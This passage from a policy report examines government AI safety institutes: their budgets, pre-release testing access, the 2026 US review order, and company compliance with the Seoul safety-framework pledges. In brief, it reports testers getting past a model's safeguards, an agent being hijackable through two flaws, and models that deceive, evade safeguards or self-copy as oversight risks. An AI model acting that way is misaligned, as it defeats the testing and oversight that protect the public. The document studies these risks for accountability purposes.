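Obernolte himself called that level "insufficient". He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, arguing that the centre would have too many responsibilities for the smaller sum, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also offered and withdrew an amendment to remove a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher figure too, but wanted to settle it later to avoid putting the bill's progress at risk.

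The committee's vote gave the centre no money. The House and the Senate would have to pass the bill, and Congress would have to appropriate the funds each year. Establishing the centre in law could still matter more than the $20 million, because a commerce secretary would find it harder to rewrite its tasks by announcement, as Howard Lutnick did in 2025. But Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have also put the proposal into a wider draft that would override many state AI laws, and members who support the centre may vote against that version.

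In November 2026 the US centre still had a budget of $10 million a year. The Associated Press, in the report carried by ABC News, put this at about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. It also reported departures from the centre but gave no headcount. The UK's 2023 claim to be investing more than any other country therefore still holds in comparison with the US, where most of the leading developers are based.

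| Institute | Sum announced or proposed | Period | Latest confirmed annual budget | Staff | Date of figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £240 million | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £60 million (2026/27) | More than 100 technical staff | Sum: June 2025. Budget: May 2026. Staff: July 2026 |
| The same, additional money | £120 million | Not stated with the sum | Not included in the £60 million | – | October 2026 |
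| US centre (CAISI, then CAISSI) | $120 million, in a House bill | Fiscal 2027 to 2032 | $10 million | Not checked | Bill: June 2026. Budget: November 2026 |
| Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, France, India, EU AI Office | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | – |

### What a budget leaves out

Ranking institutes by budget can mislead, because a budget measures how much effort a government is making, while safety depends on which models an institute can test and how well. Two institutes with the same budget could differ greatly in this capacity if one had better staff or free use of a supercomputer.

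Computing power is the clearest case. The British institute has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities, 25 times its annual budget. It shares these machines with other researchers, but it could not have bought anything comparable itself. It needs them for its tests. In a July 2026 briefing, the institute warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A model that fails to break into a network in a cheap test may succeed when the tester pays for more computing, so an institute that can only afford the cheap test may report that the model is safer than it is.

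Staff are difficult to hire even with a larger budget. Government pay scales are usually well below what AI companies offer, and hiring rules can be just as restrictive. If Congress raised the American centre's funding to $100 million but kept the cap on technical experts, much of the money would have to be spent on other things. The British institute has still recruited some senior people from industry, including one of its research directors, who came from Google DeepMind, and its vice-chair, who used to lead a team at OpenAI.

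The institutes also use outside expertise that doesn't appear in their accounts. In his letter to Parliament about the British institute's new name, Kyle listed the National Cyber Security Centre and the Laboratory for AI Security Research among the institute's partners. The American centre can call on the Departments of Defense and Energy, which have far more money than it does and employ weapons scientists. The eight-to-one difference between the British and American budgets therefore probably exaggerates the difference in what the two governments can test, at least where weapons are concerned.

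The UK's October package included a new AI Biosecurity Lab, separate from the institute, with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for using their models. The credits are valued at prices the companies set themselves. They would add to the lab's capacity but also make it dependent on two developers.

The objection is right about comparisons between countries, where too much lies outside the budget, but it is weaker for one institute over time. Between 2025/26 and 2026/27 the British institute's budget fell by 13%, while its partners and computing access did not obviously improve and, by its own account, good tests were expensive. An institute in that position has to test fewer models, test them less thoroughly or find someone else to pay. The American centre has to make the same choice with about an eighth of the money, and the companies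 whose models it tests are the organisations best able to give it free computing and engineers' time.

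## Testing models before release: what access was promised and what was given

A safety institute can test an unreleased model only if the company that made it agrees. After a slow start, the leading American developers began to let the British institute and the American centre test models early, and by 2026 the British institute usually had access to major models before the public did. But this access depended on goodwill, and in September 2026 the White House asked two companies to withhold new models from the British institute. The public still learns little about what testers find or what companies do in response.

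### What the Bletchley participants left open

Ten companies took part in the testing session at Bletchley, counting Google and Google DeepMind separately. They and the governments present agreed in principle on testing before and after release.

The participants gave the leading role to the developer's own government. According to the UK Government's record of the session, governments recognised a growing role in ensuring that outsiders evaluated frontier models "developed within their countries", working with other governments "as appropriate". They planned to share the results, when they safely could, with countries where the models would be deployed. Most of the companies were American, so the United States would be responsible for most of the testing, and the British institute had no special claim to test American models.

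In its press release, the UK Government presented the pledge to test models before release as a move away from leaving companies to decide alone whether their models were safe. But the participants did not settle which models counted as the "next generation", so a company could leave out a minor upgrade or a model it used only internally. They did not say how long before release testing should start, so it could be six months or one afternoon. They also did not specify what kind of access testers should have, or what should happen after a bad result.

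A company could give an institute three days to test a model through a chat window, learn that the model could help someone make a nerve agent, and release it on schedule without breaking any specific commitment about testing. It would, however, have neglected its general responsibility to reduce risks, which the participants had acknowledged.

### Four degrees of access

"Access" can mean any of the following:

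- **Public interface:** the tester uses the model as any customer could, after release.
- **Early interface:** the tester uses the same kind of interface before release, with the safeguards on.
- **Model without safeguards:** the company provides a version that does not refuse dangerous requests.
- **Internal documents:** the company shares records such as its own test results or details of how its safeguards work.

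If a model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, a tester using the public interface learns only that the safeguards held against the prompts they tried. Testing a version without safeguards can show whether the model can give correct instructions, which matters if criminals later get around the safeguards or steal the model's weights.

Companies make a similar distinction in their own work. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes a process in which companies assess a model's capabilities and its mitigations, and says that outsiders can help with both. An outsider who gets only the safeguarded version can assess the mitigations much better than the capabilities.

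Evaluators need enough time as well as deep access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) says that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time, which can make their results less reliable. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. That approach is poorly suited to models that can work for hours with software tools, so a few days of early access are less useful now than in 2023.

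### From refusal to regular testing

In the first six months of the Bletchley arrangement, most of the companies did not give the testing access that Rishi Sunak had told the public they would. Politico reported in April 2024 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not let the UK institute test their models before release, though Google DeepMind had given it some access. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that such testing was a nice idea but very difficult to do. The companies had not broken the agreed text, because none of them had promised access to a particular model.

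In August 2024 the US institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that would give it access to their major new models before and after release. These were firmer than anything agreed at Bletchley, since each committed a named company to giving a named tester access. As announced, they did not require either company to wait for the test results before releasing a model, or to act on them.

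The American and British institutes then jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They published the Claude results in November, about four weeks after the model's release, and the o1 results in December, about two weeks after its release. The American testers got past Claude's built-in safeguards in most cases. This finding had no visible effect on the release, though the weakness was common at the time and not especially alarming.

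Access deepened in 2025. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic both said they had given government testers versions of their systems with safeguards switched off. The American centre also had early access to OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user. The centre found two security flaws that an attacker could combine to take over the agent about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. This is one of the clearest public examples of a government test leading to a repair, although most of the detail comes from OpenAI.

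By July 2026 the UK institute typically tested advanced models before release. The companies had therefore done much of what Sunak announced, though later than he implied.

The institutes have also run joint testing exercises through their international network. In the first, in November 2024, American, British and Singaporean experts led tests of Meta's Llama 3.1, whose weights Meta had published months earlier. Later exercises covered more languages and AI agents. The exercises were mainly meant to improve and compare testing methods, which did not require an unreleased model. They follow through on the governments' plan at Bletchley to work towards shared methods, but they were not pre-release tests.

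### The American review of 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on early government access to models. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) compared it to the mandatory Biden-era requirement that Trump had revoked in January 2025. The new scheme is voluntary. According to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft, the order bars its use to create a mandatory licensing system.

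The order answers some questions that Bletchley left open. Officials must develop a classified process for measuring a model's advanced cyber capabilities and set a threshold above which it becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models exceed it, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days. Protections for that access cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, according to Pillsbury, another law firm.

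Those 30 days come before the developer releases the model to other "trusted partners", which may be well before it reaches the public. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) described the period more loosely, as the days before a broader release. The threshold depends on cyber capabilities, so the order would not cover a model merely because it was unusually helpful to someone making a biological weapon. The order also lets the developer release a model after a bad result.

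Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials had finished the detailed framework by the 1 August deadline, but the White House would not disclose its contents or who had seen it. The benchmarks and thresholds were classified, but the framework itself was not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Stan (2026) wrote in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview. A coalition from the left and right wanted the government to publish the text.

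Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for records on the US government's AI testing framework. The government released 132 pages in September, but they revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The administration later declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the nonprofit, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

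Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC in July that the Trump administration was also dictating which companies and other organisations could use the latest models. A White House official replied that the administration does not approve private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), which carried CNBC's report.

In September this affected the UK. Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until American authorities had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) identified the models as Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The companies had launched all three on 22 September, two days before Politico's report, so the institute could still have tested them as a customer. But it lost the chance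 to test them before release, and perhaps to test a version without safeguards.

A senior American official justified the request by saying "they're American companies" and that this was the policy for every new frontier model. The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before it shared the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). That concern is reasonable if a model can find flaws in widely used software, and the request fits the leading role that Bletchley gave to a developer's own government. But excluding an ally until after release is hard to reconcile with the participants' plan to collaborate on testing.

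On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the policy and that American developers could again give the UK early access. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The UK had apparently regained its access, but the US government had been able to interrupt it without changing any law or breaking any agreement.

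The administration has since turned to private auditors too. Six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on safety practices on 29 September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). They have now agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Stan (2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

| Degree of access | Known case | What the public received |
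|---|---|---|
| Public interface or published weights | First joint exercise of the institutes' network, on Llama 3.1 (2024) | Methods and results |
| Early interface, at least | US and UK tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 (2024) | Detailed reports, after release |
| Early access of unknown depth | US review under the June 2026 order | Neither the framework nor the thresholds |
| Model without safeguards | OpenAI and Anthropic systems given to government testers (2025) | Mainly the companies' accounts |
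| Internal documents and other nonpublic information | METR's *Frontier Risk Report* on four developers (2026) | A report, with some context removed |

### One evaluation, from agreement to publication

A tester may have good access and still produce nothing that others can use. Brookings makes this point in the title of *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). DualChem, a chemistry test that the American centre developed with the company Scale AI, measures how models handle questions whose answers could serve either a good or a harmful purpose. It is a well-documented example of how much an outsider can check.

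Scale and the government announced their partnership in February 2025, and the government chose chemistry as the subject of the first benchmark, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Experts curated 600 questions on topics such as molecular design and synthesis, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. Scale ran the test on about 30 frontier models and published the results on 28 October 2026, about 20 months after the announcement.

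The models answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. They often identified a question as dual-use and answered it anyway. The researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

Outsiders can confirm that the partnership exists and compare the published scores. But Scale keeps the test data private so that models cannot learn the answers in training, which means outsiders cannot rerun the test, look for mistakes in the marking, or see whether the best models did well on the most dangerous questions. It is also unclear what the government did with the results. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said that analysing them and making policy decisions was the government's job.

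DualChem is also easier to check than a pre-release test, because anyone with a customer account could put 600 questions to a released model. A sceptic could at least write a similar test and compare the results. Nobody outside the company can do that with a version it never released.

### How companies responded to bad results

The best evidence on what happens after a test is the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three colleagues published in November 2026. They extracted 1,120 distinct findings from 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, dated March 2023 to August 2026.

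They classified 211 of the findings as adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. For the main analysis, they used 179 findings that met their preset criteria for significant risk. They then looked for a public response from the company. To count, the response had to be specific and proportionate, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company had to attribute it explicitly to the finding.

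The researchers found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%. They documented some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 findings, or 19%, but only one case involved binding action.

The 86% figure is a better measure of how well companies account for their actions than of how safe their models are. Companies may have acted on some of those serious warnings, since the study cannot distinguish a company that quietly fixed a flaw from one that did nothing. Companies have reasons to fix flaws quietly, including embarrassment and the risk of advertising a weakness. The study also relies on published reports, so it misses any problem found before release that neither the institute nor the company discloses, whether or not the company fixes it.

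Even so, the result is a serious criticism of the Bletchley arrangement, which was meant to support public trust. Casper and colleagues compared AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that formal mechanisms for response, verification and follow-up could make companies act more consistently on what testers find.

Companies' own publications, mainly system cards that describe a model and its safety tests, do not fill the gap. System cards often mention outside testers only in general terms and give few details of their methods, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that 68% were internal. Some of the outside evaluators received money from developers whose models they helped to evaluate.

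### How much secrecy the tests need

There are good reasons to keep parts of a test secret. A full report on a model's knowledge of nerve agents could help someone make them, and a classified cyber benchmark may contain attack methods that still work. Deeper access also creates security risks, since a tester's copy of an unsafeguarded model would be valuable to a thief. RUSI, a British defence and security research institute, consulted 39 experts, some from AI companies, and drew up a matrix of the risks of different types of access (RUSI, 2026).

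Developers also have trade secrets to protect, and *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) describes how this conflicts with testers' need for information. Testers need secrecy too, because if DualChem's questions leaked, a developer could train a model on them, and later scores would mean little. A company that expected an institute to publish everything might refuse to hand over its next model, and the institute could not force the company to provide it.

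These arguments justify withholding test questions, dangerous answers and technical details, but they are much weaker reasons for withholding the fact that a test took place or its overall result. They also do little to explain why the White House has withheld a framework it does not consider classified. Because of the secrecy, the public has to trust that the government would act on a bad result, even though the American centre also has a duty to promote the industry it tests and officials have reportedly asked its staff to answer informally to the White House.

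METR's risk report suggests that a tester can get confidential information and still publish. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR nonpublic information without requiring it to get their approval before publication. One drawback was that METR removed some supporting context without marking each omission. But the companies could not suppress the report, as they could have if their agreements had included an exit clause letting them block unfavourable findings.

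*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that the company and an oversight body receive the full report, including confidential material. The public would get a structured statement of what the evaluation covered, its overall result and its limitations.

The American and British governments could now publish a statement for every model they test, giving the dates of access, the version tested, whether its safeguards were on, and whether the testers found a serious problem before release. The statement would be almost useless to an attacker, and it would show when a company had released a model despite a bad result.

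## Publishing a safety framework: who did, who was late and who did not

Twelve of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments have published a safety framework. Two more have published documents that partly qualify, and the other six appear to have published nothing. The deadline was 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

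Since the deadline, the split between companies that published a safety framework and those that did not seems to have become permanent. METR listed the same twelve companies in March and December 2025. The main change in between was that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, replaced its draft with a final version, more than six months late.

### The record of all 20 signatories

The four late signatories, which joined on 7 February 2025, were the chip designer Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI, according to MLex (2025).

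The table below starts from the two editions of METR's review of published frameworks. The March 2025 edition lists twelve companies and mentions in a footnote that IBM and Samsung had published "similar documents" in response to the Seoul commitments. Zhipu now calls itself Z.ai.

| Signatory | Signed | Framework first public | State in March 2025 | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | May 2024 | February 2025 | Published | Published (December 2025) |
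| Anthropic | May 2024 | September 2023 | Published | Version 3.4 (2026) |
| Cohere | May 2024 | February 2025 | Published | Published (December 2025) |
| G42 | May 2024 | By March 2025 | Published | Published (December 2025) |
| Google | May 2024 | By August 2024 | Published | Version 3.1 (June 2026) |
| IBM | May 2024 | By March 2025 | Partial | Partial (December 2025) |
| Inflection | May 2024 | – | Nothing | Nothing (December 2025) |
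| Meta | May 2024 | By March 2025 | Published | New framework, version 2 (June 2026) |
| Microsoft | May 2024 | By March 2025 | Published | Published (December 2025) |
| Mistral | May 2024 | – | Nothing | Nothing (June 2026) |
| Naver | May 2024 | By March 2025 | Published | Published (December 2025) |
| OpenAI | May 2024 | By August 2024 | Published | Published (June 2026) |
| Samsung | May 2024 | By March 2025 | Partial | Partial (December 2025) |
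| Technology Innovation Institute | May 2024 | – | Nothing | Nothing (December 2025) |
| xAI | May 2024 | February 2025 (draft) | Draft only | Final version August 2025, replaced December 2025 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | May 2024 | – | Nothing | Nothing (June 2026) |
| 01.AI | February 2025 | – | Nothing | Nothing (December 2025) |
| Magic | February 2025 | By March 2025 | Published | Published (December 2025) |
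| MiniMax | February 2025 | – | Nothing | Nothing (December 2025) |
| Nvidia | February 2025 | By March 2025 | Published | Published (December 2025) |

"By March 2025" is the latest possible date, because METR's review came out some weeks after the summit. A company in that group could have missed the deadline by a few days. The file names of Amazon's and Cohere's documents point to February 2025, so both companies were probably working close to the deadline.

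Anthropic had published its framework eight months before it promised to have one. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also had frameworks, which METR had compared by August 2024. The deadline was therefore easy for these three companies to meet, but their cases don't show whether the summit caused the others to publish.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which collected evidence until 3 June 2026, covers seven of the signatories and confirms that Mistral and Z.ai had still not published a framework. The evidence on Inflection and the Technology Innovation Institute is older, so they could have published one in 2026 without either review recording it.

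A company listed as having published a framework may have replaced it since. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them from 2026.

### xAI's draft and its late final version

xAI is the only signatory that clearly published a final framework late. The copy of its draft that METR linked to in March has the date 20 February 2025 in its file name, ten days after the deadline. The final version is dated 20 August 2025.

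Even if xAI had posted an earlier copy of the draft in time, it is doubtful that a draft should count. In xAI's favour, the Seoul commitments don't require a framework to be final, and companies are expected to revise their approaches. OpenAI's framework was still labelled "beta" when METR reviewed it in March 2025, and nobody seriously argues that OpenAI failed to publish one.

Judged by the wording of its draft rather than the label, xAI missed the deadline. OpenAI's beta committed the company to deploying only models with a risk score of "medium" or below after safeguards. xAI's draft described measures that "could be used to manage and improve the safety of AI systems", which the company might take later but had not committed to.

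The final version was somewhat firmer. In its December 2025 edition, METR found accountability measures and conditions for halting deployment that it had not found in xAI's draft. But METR no longer counted xAI among the companies that say when or how often they will test their models, and xAI's final version still referred to procedures that the company "may utilize".

Four months later the company replaced this version too. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), last updated on 30 December, says it complies with California's law on frontier AI. That law took effect two days later and requires large developers to publish and follow a framework, so publishing one is no longer voluntary for xAI and the other large developers the law covers.

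### Calculating the compliance rate

The share of companies that kept the pledge depends on which companies one includes and what counts as a framework.

| What is counted | Companies | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original signatories with a final framework, March 2025 | 9 of 16 | 56% |
| Original signatories with a framework, December 2025 | 10 of 16 | 63% |
| All signatories with a framework, December 2025 | 12 of 20 | 60% |
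| All signatories, including partial documents | 14 of 20 | 70% |

The original 16 signatories are the right group for judging whether companies met the 10 February deadline, because they had almost nine months to write a framework. The four late signatories had three days. It would be harsh to say that MiniMax, which signed on 7 February, broke its promise by missing the deadline. The late signatories have since had plenty of time, so it makes sense to include all 20 companies when assessing the position today.

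Another widely cited figure, "12 of 16", or 75%, is misleading. The twelve companies with frameworks include Nvidia and Magic, which were not among the original 16. The figure therefore includes their frameworks in the count but leaves the companies out of the total. The total also omits MiniMax and 01.AI, which joined on the same day as Nvidia and Magic but published no framework.

The same figure, twelve of sixteen, is correct if it counts the ten original signatories that have a framework plus IBM and Samsung, which have partial documents. But these are not the same twelve companies as in the incorrect count, and a writer who uses the figure this way needs to say that it includes partial documents.

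Some published verdicts are much worse than these rates because they measure more than whether a company published a framework. In February 2025 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, found that most of the original 16 had left at least one component of the promise unfulfilled, according to a press release that Journal of Cyber Policy published as *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). The group named Meta among them, although Meta had a framework.

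### Documents and companies that are hard to classify

Samsung's document covers on-device AI, which runs on products such as phones instead of in a data centre. The most capable models are far too large to run on such products, so the document deals with the kind of AI least likely to help someone make a biological weapon. It is not the framework on severe risks that Samsung promised. Samsung could reply that this is the AI it sells, which would be a good reason to say that it has no frontier models.

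IBM's document mainly summarizes its existing practices. The commitments did not require companies to invent new ones, so such a summary is acceptable if the practices include the thresholds and procedures that the commitments describe. METR left IBM out of its comparison, which suggests that IBM's practices do not include them, or at least not clearly enough.

METR is not entirely strict about this itself. It counts Cohere among the twelve, although it notes that Cohere's framework focuses on risks to business customers, such as malware and insecure code, and not solely on catastrophes. If Cohere counts, there is some case for counting Samsung and IBM too, which would raise the total to 14 of all 20 signatories, or 70%. Excluding Cohere lowers the total to 11 of 20, or 55%, and to 9 of the original 16.

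Inflection's missing framework is in practice the least worrying of the six, because the company no longer builds frontier models and a framework would have little to cover. It still signed an undertaking to publish one. A short public statement that it had stopped building frontier models, and would publish a framework if it started again, would have settled the matter. It has made no such statement, so outsiders can't tell whether it considers itself exempt or has forgotten the pledge.

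Mistral has less of an excuse, because it is France's best-known AI developer and the deadline was a summit in Paris. It has also signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which commits developers of the most capable models to set up a safety and security framework before placing them on the market. Mistral may therefore have a framework that it has not made public, which would be better than having none but would still break its Seoul promise to publish one.

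The Technology Innovation Institute, a research body in Abu Dhabi, has not published a safety framework either. G42, a company in the same city, has published one, so local conditions are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### The Chinese signatories and the argument from state regulation

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of the three Chinese signatories has published a framework, while 12 of the other 17 have. It says the remaining eight of the 20 signatories failed to honour the pledge, so it counts IBM and Samsung as failures despite their partial documents. Its total appears to come from METR's work, so it isn't an independent check of the list.

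One explanation, which has some merit, is that Chinese companies answer to the state, and regulation there serves the purpose of voluntary frameworks elsewhere. Since August 2023, China has required providers of public generative AI services that could influence public opinion to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. A national standard from April 2025 adds detailed technical criteria covering 31 categories of risk. These requirements are stronger in one respect than the Seoul commitments, which leave the assessment to the company.

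The Chinese rules, however, primarily target content and security harms rather than catastrophes, according to Zhang and colleagues. To pass the assessment, a provider must show, among other things, that its model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination and respects individual rights. The 31 categories in the standard also cover content safety, commercial fairness and the reliability of the service. A company could apparently satisfy the rules without finding out whether its model would help someone make a biological weapon.

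Chinese officials do take such dangers seriously. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, saw growing concern in China about the abuse of open-source models and about loss of control. The country's main AI standards body addressed such dangers in its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of September 2025, but the framework is guidance that companies do not have to follow.

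Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, also signed a set of domestic safety commitments in December 2024 under a state-backed industry alliance, and five more joined an updated version in July 2025. They promised to test models before release and fix the problems they find. According to Zhang and colleagues, the pledges do not require companies to publish a framework with thresholds. A survey by Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results of their risk evaluations.

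The biggest weakness in the argument from regulation is timing. The rules on registration and assessment were already nine months old when Zhipu signed in Seoul, and MiniMax and 01.AI signed later still, so all three knew what Chinese law required when they promised a framework. The argument works better for DeepSeek and Alibaba, which never signed the Seoul commitments.

A Chinese company could start from the model framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025 for developers to adopt. It has "yellow lines" for early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risk, with detailed thresholds for cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. Zhang and colleagues want Chinese regulators to make such frameworks compulsory, which suggests that existing rules do not already serve the same purpose.

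Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute in a survey that it had "No official Safety Framework published (yet)". It said it had an internal plan for keeping very advanced AI under control, but had not published it because the field was changing quickly. It also reported a formal emergency plan and a tested ability to withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours. These are the company's own claims, but they suggest that it already has some material for a framework.

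In August 2026 Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, by two weeks. The company said it needed the time to test and strengthen safeguards because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay before.

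Z.ai's two-week delay counts in its favour, and some companies with a safety framework have done less. But Z.ai warned the public about its own model's hacking ability, so it can hardly claim that the model is too weak for the Seoul commitments to matter. That makes its failure to publish a framework harder to excuse. Releasing weights is also unusually hard to reverse, because a company cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. Without a published framework, outsiders cannot tell what test result would have made Z.ai wait longer or withhold the weights.

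## Defining a threshold: what would count as an intolerable risk

At Seoul, companies promised to define the point at which a model's risks would be intolerable without further safeguards. By December 2025, nine of the 20 signatories had published thresholds for dangerous capabilities, according to METR. Some are clear enough for a company to recognise a breach, and OpenAI declared a breach in September 2026. Others are so vague that it is hard to imagine a test that would show whether a model had breached them.

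Separately, governments planned to work on shared thresholds. The declarations of the next two summits contain none, and lawmakers have since left companies to write their own.

### Two pledges that are easy to confuse

In paragraph II of the Seoul commitments, each company pledged to set its own thresholds. Governments made their pledge a day later, in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, said in the government's press release that companies would establish "thresholds of risk beyond which they won't release their models", and countries would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe".

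The ministers wanted to identify the point at which a model would pose a severe risk without added safeguards. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* described this as setting "red lines", which suggests a ban on crossing them, but the ministers did not propose one. Even so, an agreement between governments on how much help with a biological weapon was too much would have let outsiders hold every developer to the same standard, a big advantage over the company pledge.

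The ministers suggested judging a model by its capabilities, its tendencies, how well its safeguards withstand attack, how people might misuse it and how widely it would be available. On the loss of human oversight, they mentioned models that deceive people, get around safeguards or copy themselves without permission. But they didn't say at what point any of these would make a risk intolerable, and they had less than nine months to develop proposals before the Paris summit.

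Neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi declaration sets a threshold for severe risk. This omission doesn't prove that work on thresholds stopped, since officials may have exchanged proposals in private or through the network of safety institutes.

The main official rules issued since then require companies to have thresholds but don't say where to put them. METR quotes two of them. The EU's code of practice tells developers to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, company frameworks served as a foundation for both SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, so it is not surprising that the rules leave companies so much discretion.

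California specifies how large a catastrophe has to be. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the company's legal obligations, covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. This defines the size of the harm, but not how likely such an incident may be before a company has to hold back a model. The American executive order of June 2026 goes further by having officials set a threshold for cyber capabilities. But that threshold is classified, and a model that crosses it only becomes eligible for a voluntary review.

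The idea of shared thresholds returned on 30 November 2026, when Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI proposed common safety standards for developers in *People must remain in control of the future*. At each of a series of thresholds, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going further, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI left open where the threshold should be, the question the ministers had hoped to answer before Paris.

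### What a threshold can measure

The Seoul commitments let companies define thresholds by a model's capabilities, its estimated risk, its safeguards or the setting in which people will use it.

A capability threshold describes what a model can do, regardless of its safeguards. To test whether a model can help a beginner make a pathogen, a company can give some volunteers the model and others only the internet, then compare how they do on laboratory tasks. Such uplift trials are slow, so companies also use question sets and automated tests. METR reported that Anthropic evaluated Claude 3.7 Sonnet with uplift trials, a public biology benchmark, and a test of how well the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen.

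A risk threshold limits how likely and how large the harm may be. To apply one, a company has to estimate how many people would attempt an attack, how much the model would improve their chances and how many people would die. Google DeepMind's biological threshold, as METR quoted it in December 2025, resembles a risk threshold. A model reaches it if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional "expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is a quantity, but the wording doesn't include a figure for it.

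A safeguard threshold concerns how well the protections work, which a company can measure by paying experts to break them. OpenAI's first framework took this approach by applying its release limit to a model's score after safeguards. The setting matters too, since a model that is acceptable for fifty vetted researchers may be intolerable as a free download.

Most published thresholds are about capabilities, so they fit awkwardly with paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments, which requires companies to keep the remaining risk below the threshold. A filter that blocks questions about pathogens doesn't reduce what the model knows about them, so a model that has crossed a capability threshold stays above it. The company therefore needs another standard for judging whether its safeguards are good enough, and that standard is usually vaguer. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example,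 requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

When OpenAI's Astra model crossed such a threshold, the company had to add safeguards but could still release it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the top level for cyber capabilities in its framework. A model is at that level if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements, and on 1 September it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had crossed the threshold. Two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, with what its *Safety overview* (2026) described as much stronger protections.

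Astra has also reached the highest cyber tier in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, because that tier has almost the same wording as the Critical level. To comply with the EU's code, OpenAI needs a higher tier that Astra has not reached.

### Four thresholds compared with the Seoul text

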